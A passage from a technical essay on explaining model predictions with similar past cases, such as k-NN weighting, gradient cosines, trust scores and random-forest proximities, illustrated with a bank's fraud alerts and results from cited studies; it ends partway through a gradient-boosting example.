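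Suppose the bank uses such a model and has rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that cos(*x*, *x*′) is never negative. When the model predicts fraud, every past fraud has a gradient cosine of at least 0, and every legitimate transfer has one of at most 0. In practice, the analyst would see five past frauds beside every alert, even when the alert is a false alarm.

Hanawa and colleagues report an extreme example on CIFAR-10, where logistic regression classified only 35% of the images correctly. The gradient cosine still scored 1.00 on both the identical class test and a stricter version that required all ten closest images to have the predicted class. Euclidean distance on the pixels scored 0.24 on the basic test. The examples selected by the gradient cosine almost always supported the model's prediction, even though about two-thirds of the predictions were wrong.

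Embeddings from the last layer can have the same effect without using the predicted label. MobileNetV2, a larger network, was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, and cosine similarity between its last-layer embeddings also scored 1.00, so even its wrong predictions nearly always came with a neighbour whose class matched the prediction. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction, so cases close together there usually receive the same class. For an analyst who wants to catch false alarms, a measure with a lower score on this test may be more useful, because its neighbours can have a different class from the one the model predicted.

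The identical subclass test avoids most of this problem, since the predicted label does not reveal the subclass. The gradient cosine had the highest average there too, but not the highest score in every case. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.54, while a cosine over the embeddings from all layers scored 0.71 and the last-layer cosine only 0.32. Training a network to separate two groups does not require its last layer to distinguish cats from trucks if both belong to the same group. A model trained only to separate fraud from legitimate payments might place a stolen-card payment next to an invoice scam, which would confuse an investigator. An earlier layer may preserve more of the difference.

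In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) added a test that is harder to pass by matching classes. They put an artificial mark on some training images of a single class, so that the network could learn to use the mark as a shortcut. They then added the mark to test images of other classes and kept those that the network now assigned to the marked class. A good measure should retrieve a marked training image, since the mark misled the network. Marked images made up 3% of the training data, or roughly 30% of their class, so a measure that only matched the predicted class would succeed about 30% of the time.

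In another test, they give random wrong labels to part of the training data and check how quickly each measure brings those cases to the top of a list. Measures that favour large gradients have an advantage here because mislabelled cases tend to have large gradients. A bank could reasonably use one measure to look for errors in its case base and another to explain alerts.

### Newer tests on language models

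*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the identical class test to language models and compares the results with retraining. One of its datasets, Tulu, combines examples from 12 sources, and the class test required the top training example to come from the same source as the query. For the retraining test, the researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on 100 random subsets of the data, then measured how well each method predicted the changes in its loss.

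| Method | Same source (%) | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General text embedding | 76.6 | 1.14 |
| LoGra, a gradient-based method | 76.6 | 10.16 |
| AirRep, an embedding trained to predict the effects of retraining | 88.2 | 15.14 |

Agreement of 100 would mean that the predicted and actual rankings match perfectly. The general text embedding, which uses no information about the model under study, tied with LoGra on the class test but was almost useless for predicting the effects of retraining. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, the same embedding had the best score on the class test (90.6%) and matched LoGra on retraining. Depending on the data, the class test can therefore be an accurate or a completely misleading guide to a measure's value for questions about training influence.

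The gradient cosine has had mixed results on language models. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They took 988 of the model's training examples, each a prompt and an answer, and had another model paraphrase them. For 99.3% of the paraphrases, the gradient cosine correctly identified the original among five candidates with similar wording.

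They then paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write its own answer. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. This test is more realistic, because people usually want to explain something the model wrote itself. But the low accuracy is hard to interpret, because the model's answer may have had little in common with the original and may have been influenced more by other training examples.

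Gradients from some parts of the model gave better results than gradients from the whole model, with one type of component averaging 25.6% on the harder task. Hinterleitner and colleagues found that gradients from a well-chosen subset of components beat both the full gradient and a randomly compressed version of it, and required less computation than the compression. Saving computation matters because the full gradient for a single example takes up about 4.7 gigabytes.

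All these measures score training examples one at a time, so the top five may be near-copies of each other. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) scores the whole selection instead. The score is higher the more closely a weighted sum of the selected examples' gradients can reconstruct the query's gradient. A second copy of an example adds almost nothing to the reconstruction. The paper argues that the most influential training examples are not necessarily the most useful ones for the person reading the explanation.

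### When people see a different likeness

Two images can be close together inside a network and look nothing alike to a person. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tried to align the two kinds of similarity. The study used 200 photographs of butterflies and moths and 3,166 chest X-rays, some normal and some showing pneumonia. Ordinary networks classified the photographs with 97.5% accuracy and the X-rays with 97.3%.

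Liu and colleagues collected judgments of similarity from people they recruited online. Each person saw a reference image and two candidates, and chose the candidate that looked more like the reference. This produced 4,000 judgments for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. The researchers then trained a network to minimise

*λ* × (classification loss) + (1 − *λ*) × (similarity loss),

with *λ* set to 0.5. The similarity loss for each judgment is max(*d*⁺ − *d*⁻ + 1, 0), where *d*⁺ is the distance in the network from the reference to the chosen image and *d*⁻ is the distance to the rejected one. If the distances are 2.0 and 2.4, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the rejected image is at least 1 further away than the chosen one.

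New participants then classified test images with the help of the nearest training image from each class, without seeing the model's prediction. Separate groups received examples chosen by the ordinary network, by the network trained on human judgments, or at random.

| Source of the examples | Accuracy on insects | Accuracy on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice | 77.5% | 65.9% |
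| Network trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The nearest neighbours from a highly accurate network were considerably worse than random examples on the insects, and not significantly different from them on the X-rays. Training on human judgments greatly improved the results on both tasks.

The source of the improvement is unclear. When people directly compared the two networks' neighbours from only the predicted class, they preferred those from the network trained on human judgments just 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The improvement may have come mainly from the example of the other class, which participants also saw when they classified images. If the ordinary network's example of a moth looked more like the test butterfly than its example of a butterfly did, people would choose the wrong answer.

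The participants had no medical training, so the X-ray results may not apply to radiologists, who notice different things. A simulation by Liu and colleagues suggests that what people pay attention to matters. They used drawings of two fictional insects that differ in head and body size, and simulated a person who judges similarity by a weighted distance over the visible features. When this person looked only at tail length and texture, which are irrelevant, training on their judgments barely helped (75.9% accuracy against 75.3% for the ordinary network). When the person weighted all four features equally, accuracy rose from 92.9% to 100%.

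A developer could also leave the classifier alone and train a separate network to find images that people see as similar. Liu and colleagues warn that this turns justification into persuasion, because the examples would come from a different system than the prediction. They also tested a deliberately persuasive display, which paired the nearest example of the predicted class with the most distant example of the other class. With the network trained on human judgments, accuracy on X-rays rose to 90.0%. They do not recommend this display in practice, because it pushes people towards the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

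### Distances with many features

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The average squared difference on one feature is 1/6, so with *m* features the typical distance between two cases is about √(*m*/6). But the standard deviation of the distances stays near 0.24 as *m* increases.

| Number of features | Typical distance | Spread as a share of the distance |
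|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 0.6% |

With 10,000 such features, the nearest case is only slightly closer than an average one. Mathematicians call this distance concentration, and Karolczak and Stefanowski cite it as the reason similarity calculations are unstable on raw tables with many columns.

Irrelevant features distort the distance most. Suppose only two of the bank's 100 features are relevant to fraud. Two transfers that match exactly on those two, and are random on the other 98, are typically √(98/6) = 4.04 apart. If they differ as much as possible on both relevant features, the distance rises only to 4.28. This increase is about the size of the random variation in distance, so the search would often rank a transfer that differs on both relevant features as closer than one that matches on them.

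The cosine between two random directions in *m* dimensions is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*m*. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine similarity for comparing explanations in high dimensions for this reason. That seems too strict as a general rule. The gradient cosine found cases of the right class with MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million parameters. And if unrelated cases nearly always have cosines close to zero, a cosine of 0.3 in 10,000 dimensions is strong evidence of a relationship. The same cosine would be unremarkable with ten features, so a screen that shows a cosine should also show what is typical for unrelated cases.

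Real features are rarely independent, which makes concentration milder than in the table. A customer's age, income and account balance tend to be correlated, so 100 columns may contain far fewer than 100 separate pieces of information. Developers can also drop irrelevant features, reduce their weights, or compare embeddings with fewer dimensions. Karolczak and Stefanowski favour measuring distance using the model's own intermediate values. Hüllermeier prefers selecting features over embedding them, because an embedding mixes the original features into new ones with no clear meaning for the user.

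Looking at the neighbours is an easy way to check the choice of measure. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) suggests examining which past cases a nearest-neighbour method retrieved for the cases it got wrong. If an experienced investigator sees that the neighbours of a missed fraud share its amount and hour but involve a different kind of payment, the bank learns that its distance measure is missing payment type.

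## Turning similarity into weights and reading the neighbours' vote

Once the program has found the nearest past cases, it sets how much each one counts. A plain k-NN vote counts all *k* neighbours equally. Other methods give each neighbour a raw weight *v* that falls as its distance *d* from the query grows.

| Weighting | Raw weight *v* |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 |
| Inverse distance | 1/*d* |
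| Gaussian | exp(−*d*²/2*h*²) |
| Softmax | exp(−*d*/*T*) |

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. The bandwidth *h* and the temperature *T* control how fast the weight falls. A Gaussian weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance *h* and 0.14 at 2*h*. Most neural-network classifiers also use softmax to turn their class scores into probabilities.

To normalise the weights, the program divides each one by their total:

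*w*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / Σ*v*ⱼ.

The weighted vote for a class is the sum of *w*ᵢ over the neighbours with that label, and the class with the largest sum wins. Bridge and Cummins use a similarity between 0 and 1 as the raw weight, rather than deriving it from a distance. For a numerical feature, they divide the difference between the two cases by the feature's range and subtract the result from 1. They then average the similarities over the features. Some methods, such as ProtoDash, find their weights by optimisation.

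Suppose a query has five neighbours, and only the nearest was fraud. With *h* and *T* both set to 1, the normalised weights are as follows.

| Distance | Outcome | Unweighted | Inverse distance | Gaussian | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fraud | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 1 | Legitimate | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 | Legitimate | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Legitimate | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
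| 4 | Legitimate | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The fraud share is 20%, 59%, 42% or 47%, depending on the formula. The inverse-distance vote predicts fraud and the other three predict a legitimate transfer, although the cases and the distances are the same.

Inverse-distance weights have no upper limit. If the fraud were at distance 0.01 instead of 0.25, its share of the vote would rise to 97%, compared with only 43% under Gaussian weights. The formula is undefined at distance zero, so Weerts and colleagues replace the zero with a number smaller than the distance to the closest non-identical neighbour. With the other four neighbours unchanged, 0.1 would give the identical case 78% of the vote and 0.001 would give it 99.7%, so an exact copy with a wrong label could decide the vote almost alone.

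### When no past case is close

Multiplying all five distances by ten puts the nearest case at 2.5 and the furthest at 40. The inverse-distance weights stay the same, as in the earlier example with two neighbours, because they depend only on the ratios between distances. Softmax weights depend on the differences between distances, so adding ten to every distance leaves them unchanged.

| Distances | Fraud share, inverse distance | Fraud share, Gaussian | Fraud share, softmax |
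|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 42% | 47% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 59% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Increased by 10 | 22% | 99.9% | 47% |

The Gaussian result is the most misleading. When every case is far away, all the weights are tiny, but the nearest case's weight shrinks less than the others. Normalisation then scales it up to almost 100%, which makes the vote practically unanimous.

The problem is visible in the raw Gaussian weights, whose total falls from 2.32 to 0.04. A program could report this total alongside the vote. *The General Theory of Localization Methods* (2026) gives a version of weighted k-NN that divides by *k* instead of the total weight. With this version, the amount for fraud in the example would fall from 0.19 to 0.009. These amounts are not shares of a vote, but they become small when no training example is close.

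A normalised weight is therefore a neighbour's share of the vote, not an absolute degree of likeness. Transfer A's weight of 0.31 on the fraud screen gives it 31% of the vote among those five transfers. If the program retrieved a sixth, A's weight would fall, even though its similarity to the query would not change.

Neither the weight nor the vote is a probability of fraud. To estimate the probability for an alert with a fraud share of 59%, the bank has to check how many earlier alerts with about the same share turned out to be fraud. If 90 out of 200 did, the probability is closer to 45%. The bank has to repeat this check whenever it changes the weighting formula, the distance measure or the case base.

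### Choosing *k* and the bandwidth

With few neighbours, the vote depends heavily on which cases are in the case base. If the true fraud rate around the query is *p*, the standard error of an unweighted share among *k* neighbours is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*), assuming the cases are independent. For a rate of 30%, this is about 20 percentage points with five neighbours, 10 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. But a larger *k* brings in less similar cases, and the share moves towards the fraud rate of the whole case base.

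Uneven weights reduce the number of cases that effectively vote. A common estimate of this number is 1/Σ*w*ᵢ². For the five neighbours above, it is 2.5 with inverse-distance weights and 3.2 with Gaussian weights.

According to *The General Theory of Localization Methods*, the most important parameter in k-NN is the number of neighbours rather than the bandwidth. That is true of an unweighted vote, but in a weighted vote it depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose the program also retrieves 100 legitimate transfers at distance 4. The fraud share drops from 59% to 13% with inverse-distance weights, because many small weights add up, but only from 42% to 41% with Gaussian weights.

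With Gaussian weights, the bandwidth has much more effect than the extra neighbours do.

| Bandwidth *h* | Fraud share among the original five |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 10 | 20% |

A very small bandwidth gives nearly all the weight to the nearest case, and a very large one weights all the neighbours almost equally. One value may not suit every query, since a bandwidth that works for everyday card payments could be far too narrow for rare transfers between companies. A developer can set *h* separately for each query, for example to the distance of its *k*th neighbour. But then the Gaussian weights stay the same even if every distance is ten times larger, because *h* grows by the same factor.

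The usual way to choose both numbers is to test candidate settings on labelled cases. For each setting, the program calculates the vote for every held-back case and compares it with the recorded outcome. A case must be excluded from its own vote, because otherwise *k* = 1 would look perfect, and copies of the case cause the same problem. The best *k* may be more cases than a person would want to read. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, chose 75 after such a search. At the other extreme, Weerts and colleagues doubt that showing only the most similar case, as Nugent and Cunningham had proposed, gives an analyst enough evidence.

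### When the neighbours disagree with the model

Hüllermeier argues that people have more reason to trust a prediction when nearly all the neighbours belong to the predicted class, and that a mixed neighbourhood is a sign of uncertainty. To interpret a disagreement, the analyst also needs to know what the model predicted for the neighbours.

Suppose the model flags a transfer, but most of its neighbours turned out to be legitimate. If the model had flagged those too, they were false alarms and a reason to distrust the new alert. If it had correctly passed them, the new transfer may differ from them in a way that points to fraud, or it may barely have crossed a threshold, like the $10,100 payment in the decision-tree example. The model and the neighbours can also disagree because some labels are wrong or because the distance measure leaves out something important.

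A simple majority is the wrong test here because fraud is rare, so the neighbours of a genuine fraud are often mostly legitimate. If one transfer in a thousand is fraud overall, a fraud share of 20% among the neighbours is 200 times the normal rate. A bank that investigates every transfer with at least a 10% chance of fraud should treat this share as support for the alert, even though four out of five neighbours were legitimate.

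Agreement among neighbours is weaker evidence when their classes are the model's own predictions. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) proposes measuring uncertainty by how often a classifier gives a case's neighbours the same class as the case. The paper warns that this agreement can be high where the classifier assigns every case the same wrong class. Using recorded outcomes avoids this problem, unless the investigators made the same mistake as the model.

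### The trust score and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

In 2018, two research groups turned agreement between a model and its training cases into a single number. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

Before measuring distances, the program can remove a chosen fraction of each class from its sparsest regions, since those cases may be outliers. It then finds the distance to the nearest remaining case of each class. In the five-neighbour example, the nearest fraud is at 0.25 and the nearest legitimate transfer at 1. Without filtering, the trust score is 4 for a prediction of fraud and 0.25 for a prediction of "legitimate". If the filter removed that fraud and the next one was at distance 5, the score for a fraud prediction would fall to 0.2. Multiplying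 every distance by ten would not change the score, because it is a ratio.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high trust score means the model agrees with the best possible classifier for the available features, and a low score means it disagrees. The theorem does not guarantee that the score can detect errors, because even the best possible classifier is wrong about some cases. If a fraud looks exactly like thousands of honest payments, the trust score will be high when the model wrongly labels it honest.

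On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the models' own confidence did. The advantage shrank when Jiang and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets, the trust score did little or no better than the models' confidence, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, as essentially negative. Weerts and colleagues object that users cannot check how a single score was derived against what they know about the field. The trust score can also take any value, which makes it hard for novices to interpret.

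Papernot and McDaniel's method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, searches for neighbours at every layer of a neural network. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is called the nonconformity. The method then compares it with the nonconformity of several hundred labelled calibration cases, which played no part in training. The support for a class is

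*p* = share of calibration cases whose nonconformity is at least as high.

The class with the highest *p* becomes the prediction, and that *p* is its credibility. For example, with 75 neighbours from each of four layers, a case has 300 neighbours. If 60 of them have a label other than fraud, and 30 of 750 calibration cases had 60 or more neighbours with a label other than their true class, then *p* for fraud is 0.04. Only 4% of the calibration cases had as little support for their true class, which is not the same as a 4% chance of fraud. The calibration cases provide a reference point that normalised weights lack.

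Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on images unlike any in the training data. When a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters, its average softmax probability for the predicted class was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. For a network trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%. The two measures are on different scales, and credibility is also often low for ordinary images, so a lower average does not prove that credibility separates strange inputs from normal ones better. Spotting strange inputs is also a different task from spotting errors on familiar ones, which make up most of an analyst's alerts.

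### Do the neighbours catch errors that the model misses?

The obvious alternative to any neighbour-based signal is the model's own confidence, usually the softmax probability of the predicted class, which requires no extra computation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found that this simple baseline performed best overall in a large comparison of methods for detecting errors in image classification (*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, 2022).

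*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat softmax. The trust score did well on some datasets but much worse on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. On those two, the network's embeddings did not separate the classes well, so the nearest case of each class was a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct.

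Results on tabular data are more varied. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the trust score with the model's confidence and with their own method. Their method finds the nearest cases in every class, gives each a similarity of exp(−*d*), and feeds these similarities and the model's class probabilities into a small network, which learns from labelled validation cases when to trust a prediction. The table shows how well each score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, as AUC in percent.

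| Task | Model | Model's confidence | Trust score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | Logistic regression | 85.3 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| Recognising letters | Random forest | 93.9 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| Recognising letters | Neural network | 90.7 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Credit-card default | Logistic regression | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Credit-card default | Random forest | 68.9 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
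| Credit-card default | Neural network | 69.0 | 60.2 | 69.7 |

The trust score beat the model's confidence only for logistic regression on letters. Logistic regression is too simple to capture the shapes of letters well, so the neighbours could add information the model had missed. On credit-card default, the task most like the bank's, the trust score was clearly worse for all three models. Combining neighbours with confidence helped in every row, but the gain was less than one point for the two stronger models on credit-card default.

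Combining distance with confidence can also make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image was from the average embedding of its predicted class. This distance had an AUC of 0.822 for detecting errors, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Confidence combined with entropy, a related measure, had an AUC of 0.924, and adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. This was one network on one dataset, and distance to a class average discards the detail that individual neighbours provide.

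Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, offer an explanation for these disappointing results. A network's last layer learns to separate the classes, and most distances between embeddings mainly reflect that separation, which the softmax probability already expresses. In one experiment, comparing a case with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved error detection by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only signal, but by only about 0.2 points when distance was combined with softmax confidence.

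They therefore remove the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most and measure distance in the remaining directions. Their score is the distance to the 100th-nearest training case of the predicted class, counting only cases that the network had classified correctly. Combined with softmax confidence, it matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The gains were largest where confidence alone performed poorly and tiny where it already performed well. A bank should therefore test whether neighbours improve on its model's score before using them to sort alerts.

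### Retrieving only cases that agree

Some systems retrieve only past cases whose label matches the prediction. Bridge and Cummins describe an earlier method that gives every case of another class a usefulness of zero. Poché and colleagues discuss a related rule, which retrieves only examples for which the model makes the same prediction. They explain that a similar example should reassure the user, and one for which the model predicts something else is confusing.

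If the program filters neighbours by the predicted label, their agreement is no evidence that the prediction is right. If the model flags the query in the five-neighbour example, the program shows the fraud at 0.25 and then fetches more distant frauds to fill the list. If the model passes the query, the program shows only legitimate transfers and leaves out that fraud, even though it is the closest case. The vote is 100% for the prediction in both cases, even if the prediction is wrong. The gradient cosine can have the same effect without an explicit filter.

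Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a popular image classifier had labelled "basketball". They retrieved the ten nearest training images from the predicted class, which showed seven black and three white basketball players. When they cropped the ball out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours all showed white tennis players. Papernot and McDaniel inferred that the ball had contributed to the first prediction. The images helped them form this hypothesis but could not reveal the mistake, because the search would have returned basketball pictures for any photograph with that prediction.

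The distances to same-class cases can still be informative, as Shin and Kim's detector shows. If the nearest past fraud is unusually far away, the alert has little support. Filtering by the model's predictions instead of the recorded labels is also less harmful, because the analyst would see similar transfers that the model had flagged, including false alarms.

Adding the nearest case of another class restores some of the missing evidence. If the model classifies the query as legitimate, the analyst sees the nearest legitimate transfer at distance 1 and a fraud at 0.25, and has an obvious reason to look again. The analyst can also compare the two cases feature by feature. But the pair cannot replace a vote among all the neighbours, because legitimate transfers vastly outnumber frauds and one will often be close to the query even when the query is fraud.

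Bridge and Cummins call this case the nearest miss, and they noticed that it can lie deep among cases of the predicted class. With *k* = 3, for example, a query's closest neighbour might be legitimate and the next two fraud, so an unweighted vote predicts fraud. They therefore look for a miss that is less similar to the nearest fraud than the query is, which makes it more likely to lie across the decision boundary. One of their methods then shows the case of the predicted class that is most similar to this miss.

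Bridge and Cummins tested their methods with data on 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs and a classifier that predicted who was over the drink-driving limit. Thirty people compared pairs of explanations and found this method's cases more convincing in 61 of 90 comparisons with other methods. The test included only correct predictions, so it could not show whether the same kind of case would make a wrong prediction convincing.

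## Models whose predictions really are weighted sums of training labels

Dodge advises against explaining predictions with similar cases unless the model is k-NN "or similar", but doesn't say which models are similar. A model qualifies if it uses stored cases and their labels to make predictions. This exception could be large, because in the Kaggle survey that Dodge cites, 74.1% of respondents used decision trees or random forests and 59.5% used gradient boosting.

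If fraud is labelled 1 and a legitimate transfer 0, a weighted k-NN score is the sum of each neighbour's weight times its label. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) use the term "example attribution" for a set of weights that reproduces a prediction this way.

Weights on training examples can reproduce a single score without describing how the model calculated it. For example, giving 0.87 of the weight to randomly chosen frauds and 0.13 to randomly chosen legitimate transfers would match a score of 0.87. Weights that describe the calculation must also give the correct score when a training label changes. In a k-NN vote, relabelling transfer A as legitimate lowers the fraud share by exactly A's weight of 0.31.

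### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree's rules lead each case to an endpoint, called a leaf. The tree's fraud score is the share of frauds among the training cases in that leaf. If the leaf contains *n* training cases, each has weight 1/*n*, and every other training case has weight zero.

A random forest averages the scores of its trees, so it also averages the weights. With *T* trees, the weight of past case *j* is

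*w*ⱼ = (1/*T*) Σ *I*ₜ(*j*)/*n*ₜ,

where *n*ₜ is the number of training cases in the query's leaf in tree *t*, and *I*ₜ(*j*) is 1 if case *j* is in that leaf and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forest has three trees, and the query lands in these leaves.

| Tree | Past transfers in the query's leaf | Fraud share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (fraud), 2 (fraud), 3 (legitimate) | 2/3 |
| Second | 1 (fraud), 4 (fraud) | 1 |
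| Third | 1 (fraud), 3, 5 and 6 (all legitimate) | 1/4 |

The forest's score is (2/3 + 1 + 1/4)/3 = 0.639. The weights are as follows.

| Past transfer | Outcome | Calculation | Weight | Trees sharing a leaf with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 | 0.361 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | Fraud | (1/3)/3 | 0.111 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | Legitimate | (1/3 + 1/4)/3 | 0.194 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Fraud | (1/2)/3 | 0.167 | 1 of 3 |
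| 5 | Legitimate | (1/4)/3 | 0.083 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | Legitimate | (1/4)/3 | 0.083 | 1 of 3 |

The weights of the three frauds add up to 0.639, the same as the score. If the bank relabelled transfer 4 as legitimate and kept the trees unchanged, the score would fall by 0.167.

The last column is the traditional measure of similarity in a forest, which Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, called proximity. If rescaled to add up to one, these proximities would give a fraud share of 0.556 instead of 0.639, because they ignore the size of the leaves. Transfers 2 and 4 each share one leaf with the query, but transfer 4 has more effect on the score because its leaf contains only one other case.

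### The RF-GAP theorem

Most forests train each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training set, so a case can appear several times or not at all. A case that a tree did not train on is "out-of-bag" for that tree, and developers often use out-of-bag predictions to estimate how well the forest will do on new data.

Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, define a proximity, RF-GAP, that takes the sampling into account. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, write it with explicit counts for repeated cases:

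*p*(*i*, *j*) = (1/|*S*ᵢ|) Σ *c*ⱼ(*t*)/|*M*ᵢ(*t*)|.

Here *S*ᵢ is the set of trees that did not train on case *i*, and the sum covers the trees in *S*ᵢ where *j* shares a leaf with *i*. *c*ⱼ(*t*) is the number of times tree *t* drew case *j*, and |*M*ᵢ(*t*)| is the total number of draws in that leaf. A new query is out-of-bag for every tree, so its proximities are the forest weights above, with each training case counted once for each time it was drawn.

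Rhodes and colleagues proved that these proximities add up to one and that the proximity-weighted sum of labels equals the forest's out-of-bag prediction. For numerical predictions, the proof only requires swapping the order of two sums. The forest averages over trees, and each tree averages the labels of the cases in a leaf. Swapping the sums shows that the total weight on the label of case *j* is *p*(*i*, *j*).

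The proof for classification assumes that every leaf contains only one class, which is true when trees grow until the classes are fully separated. If leaves are mixed, whether the result holds depends on how the forest combines its trees. Suppose the query's leaves in three trees contain 60%, 60% and 0% fraud. If each tree casts one vote for the majority in its leaf, fraud wins by two to one, but the weighted sum of labels is only 0.4. If the forest averages the three shares instead, its score is also 0.4, which the weighted sum matches exactly.

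Rhodes and colleagues checked the theorem on 19 datasets and found that votes weighted by RF-GAP had almost exactly the same error rates as the forests. They attribute the small differences to random tie-breaking. Votes weighted by Breiman's proximities usually had training error rates far below the forest's own. On Sonar, a dataset of 208 cases, the training error rate was 14.5 percentage points below the forest's 16.9%. This happens because fully grown trees always put training cases of different classes in different leaves, so Breiman's measure makes the classes look better separated than they are for new data.

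Dodge's objection therefore fails for random forests, provided that the program takes the weights from the forest itself. A Euclidean nearest-neighbour search run alongside the forest is still a separate model. Even with the forest's own weights, a list of the top five neighbours would be sound in Dodge's sense but may leave out most of the calculation. Rosaler and colleagues trained a forest on 7,500 trades in US corporate bonds and found that closely reproducing a prediction took about 500 neighbours on average.

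The labels, combined using the complete weights, also always match the forest's prediction, because the forest's score is the weighted share of labels. In an earlier system that displayed people with identical features, Dodge and colleagues found that for 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted label. This kind of mismatch cannot occur with the complete weights, so the analyst learns nothing new about whether the alert is genuine from the neighbours' agreement with it.

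### Trust scores from the forest's mistakes

A useful check on the score requires information that the score doesn't already contain, such as the forest's errors on the neighbours. For each bond price prediction, Rosaler and colleagues calculated the average error on the training cases, weighted by proximity. It was 36.67 for one bad prediction and 7.23 for an accurate one, compared with an average of 18.27 over the whole training set. Errors on new trades generally rose with this weighted average.

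They also proposed using the weighted share of the predicted class as a trust score for classification. Predictions with a higher share were more often correct, but this share is the same number as the forest's own probability for that class.

Errors on training cases can be misleadingly small, since the forest has already seen the labels. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, use out-of-bag predictions instead:

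trust score = Σ *w*ⱼ × (1 if the out-of-bag prediction for *j* was correct, otherwise 0).

If the forest in the example had been wrong about transfers 3 and 6, the trust score would be 1 − 0.194 − 0.083 = 0.72.

They tested such scores on 72 datasets by discarding the least trusted predictions step by step and measuring the accuracy of the rest. The first score's average area under the resulting curve was 0.932, barely above the 0.929 for the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which requires no neighbours. A second score, which divides the *k* largest proximities to cases of one class by the *k* largest to cases of all other classes, reached 0.965. An older score of the same type reached 0.964, so there is little reason to prefer the new one.

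For numerical predictions, the same group builds an interval around each prediction from the out-of-bag errors of the nearest cases. About 200 neighbours were generally enough for the intervals to contain the true value as often as intended. The intervals are wider where the forest's errors are larger, which helps someone decide when to check a price by hand.

### Following the labels through gradient boosting

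Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but each tree corrects the ones before it. With squared error as the loss, the model starts by predicting the average label for every case. It then fits a tree to the residuals, which are the labels minus the current predictions. In each leaf, it adds a fraction *λ* (the learning rate) of the average residual to the predictions, then calculates new residuals and fits the next tree to them.

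Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, show that the result is still a weighted sum of the training labels. Let *K*ₜ be the matrix of weights after *t* trees, with a row for each prediction and a column for each training label. All entries of *K*₀ are 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training cases. After that,

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ + *λW*ₜ(*I* − *K*ₜ₋₁).

The identity matrix *I* represents the labels themselves, so *I* − *K*ₜ₋₁ expresses the residuals in terms of the labels. Multiplying by *W*ₜ averages the rows of cases that share a leaf in tree *t*.

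Geertsema and Lu work through an example with four training cases and a learning rate of ½. The first tree puts cases 1 and 2 in one leaf and cases 3 and 4 in the other. The second tree pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. If the four cases are past transfers on which the bank lost €0, €400, €800 and €2,000, and we add a third tree with the same leaves as the first, the prediction for transfer 1 changes with each tree as follows.

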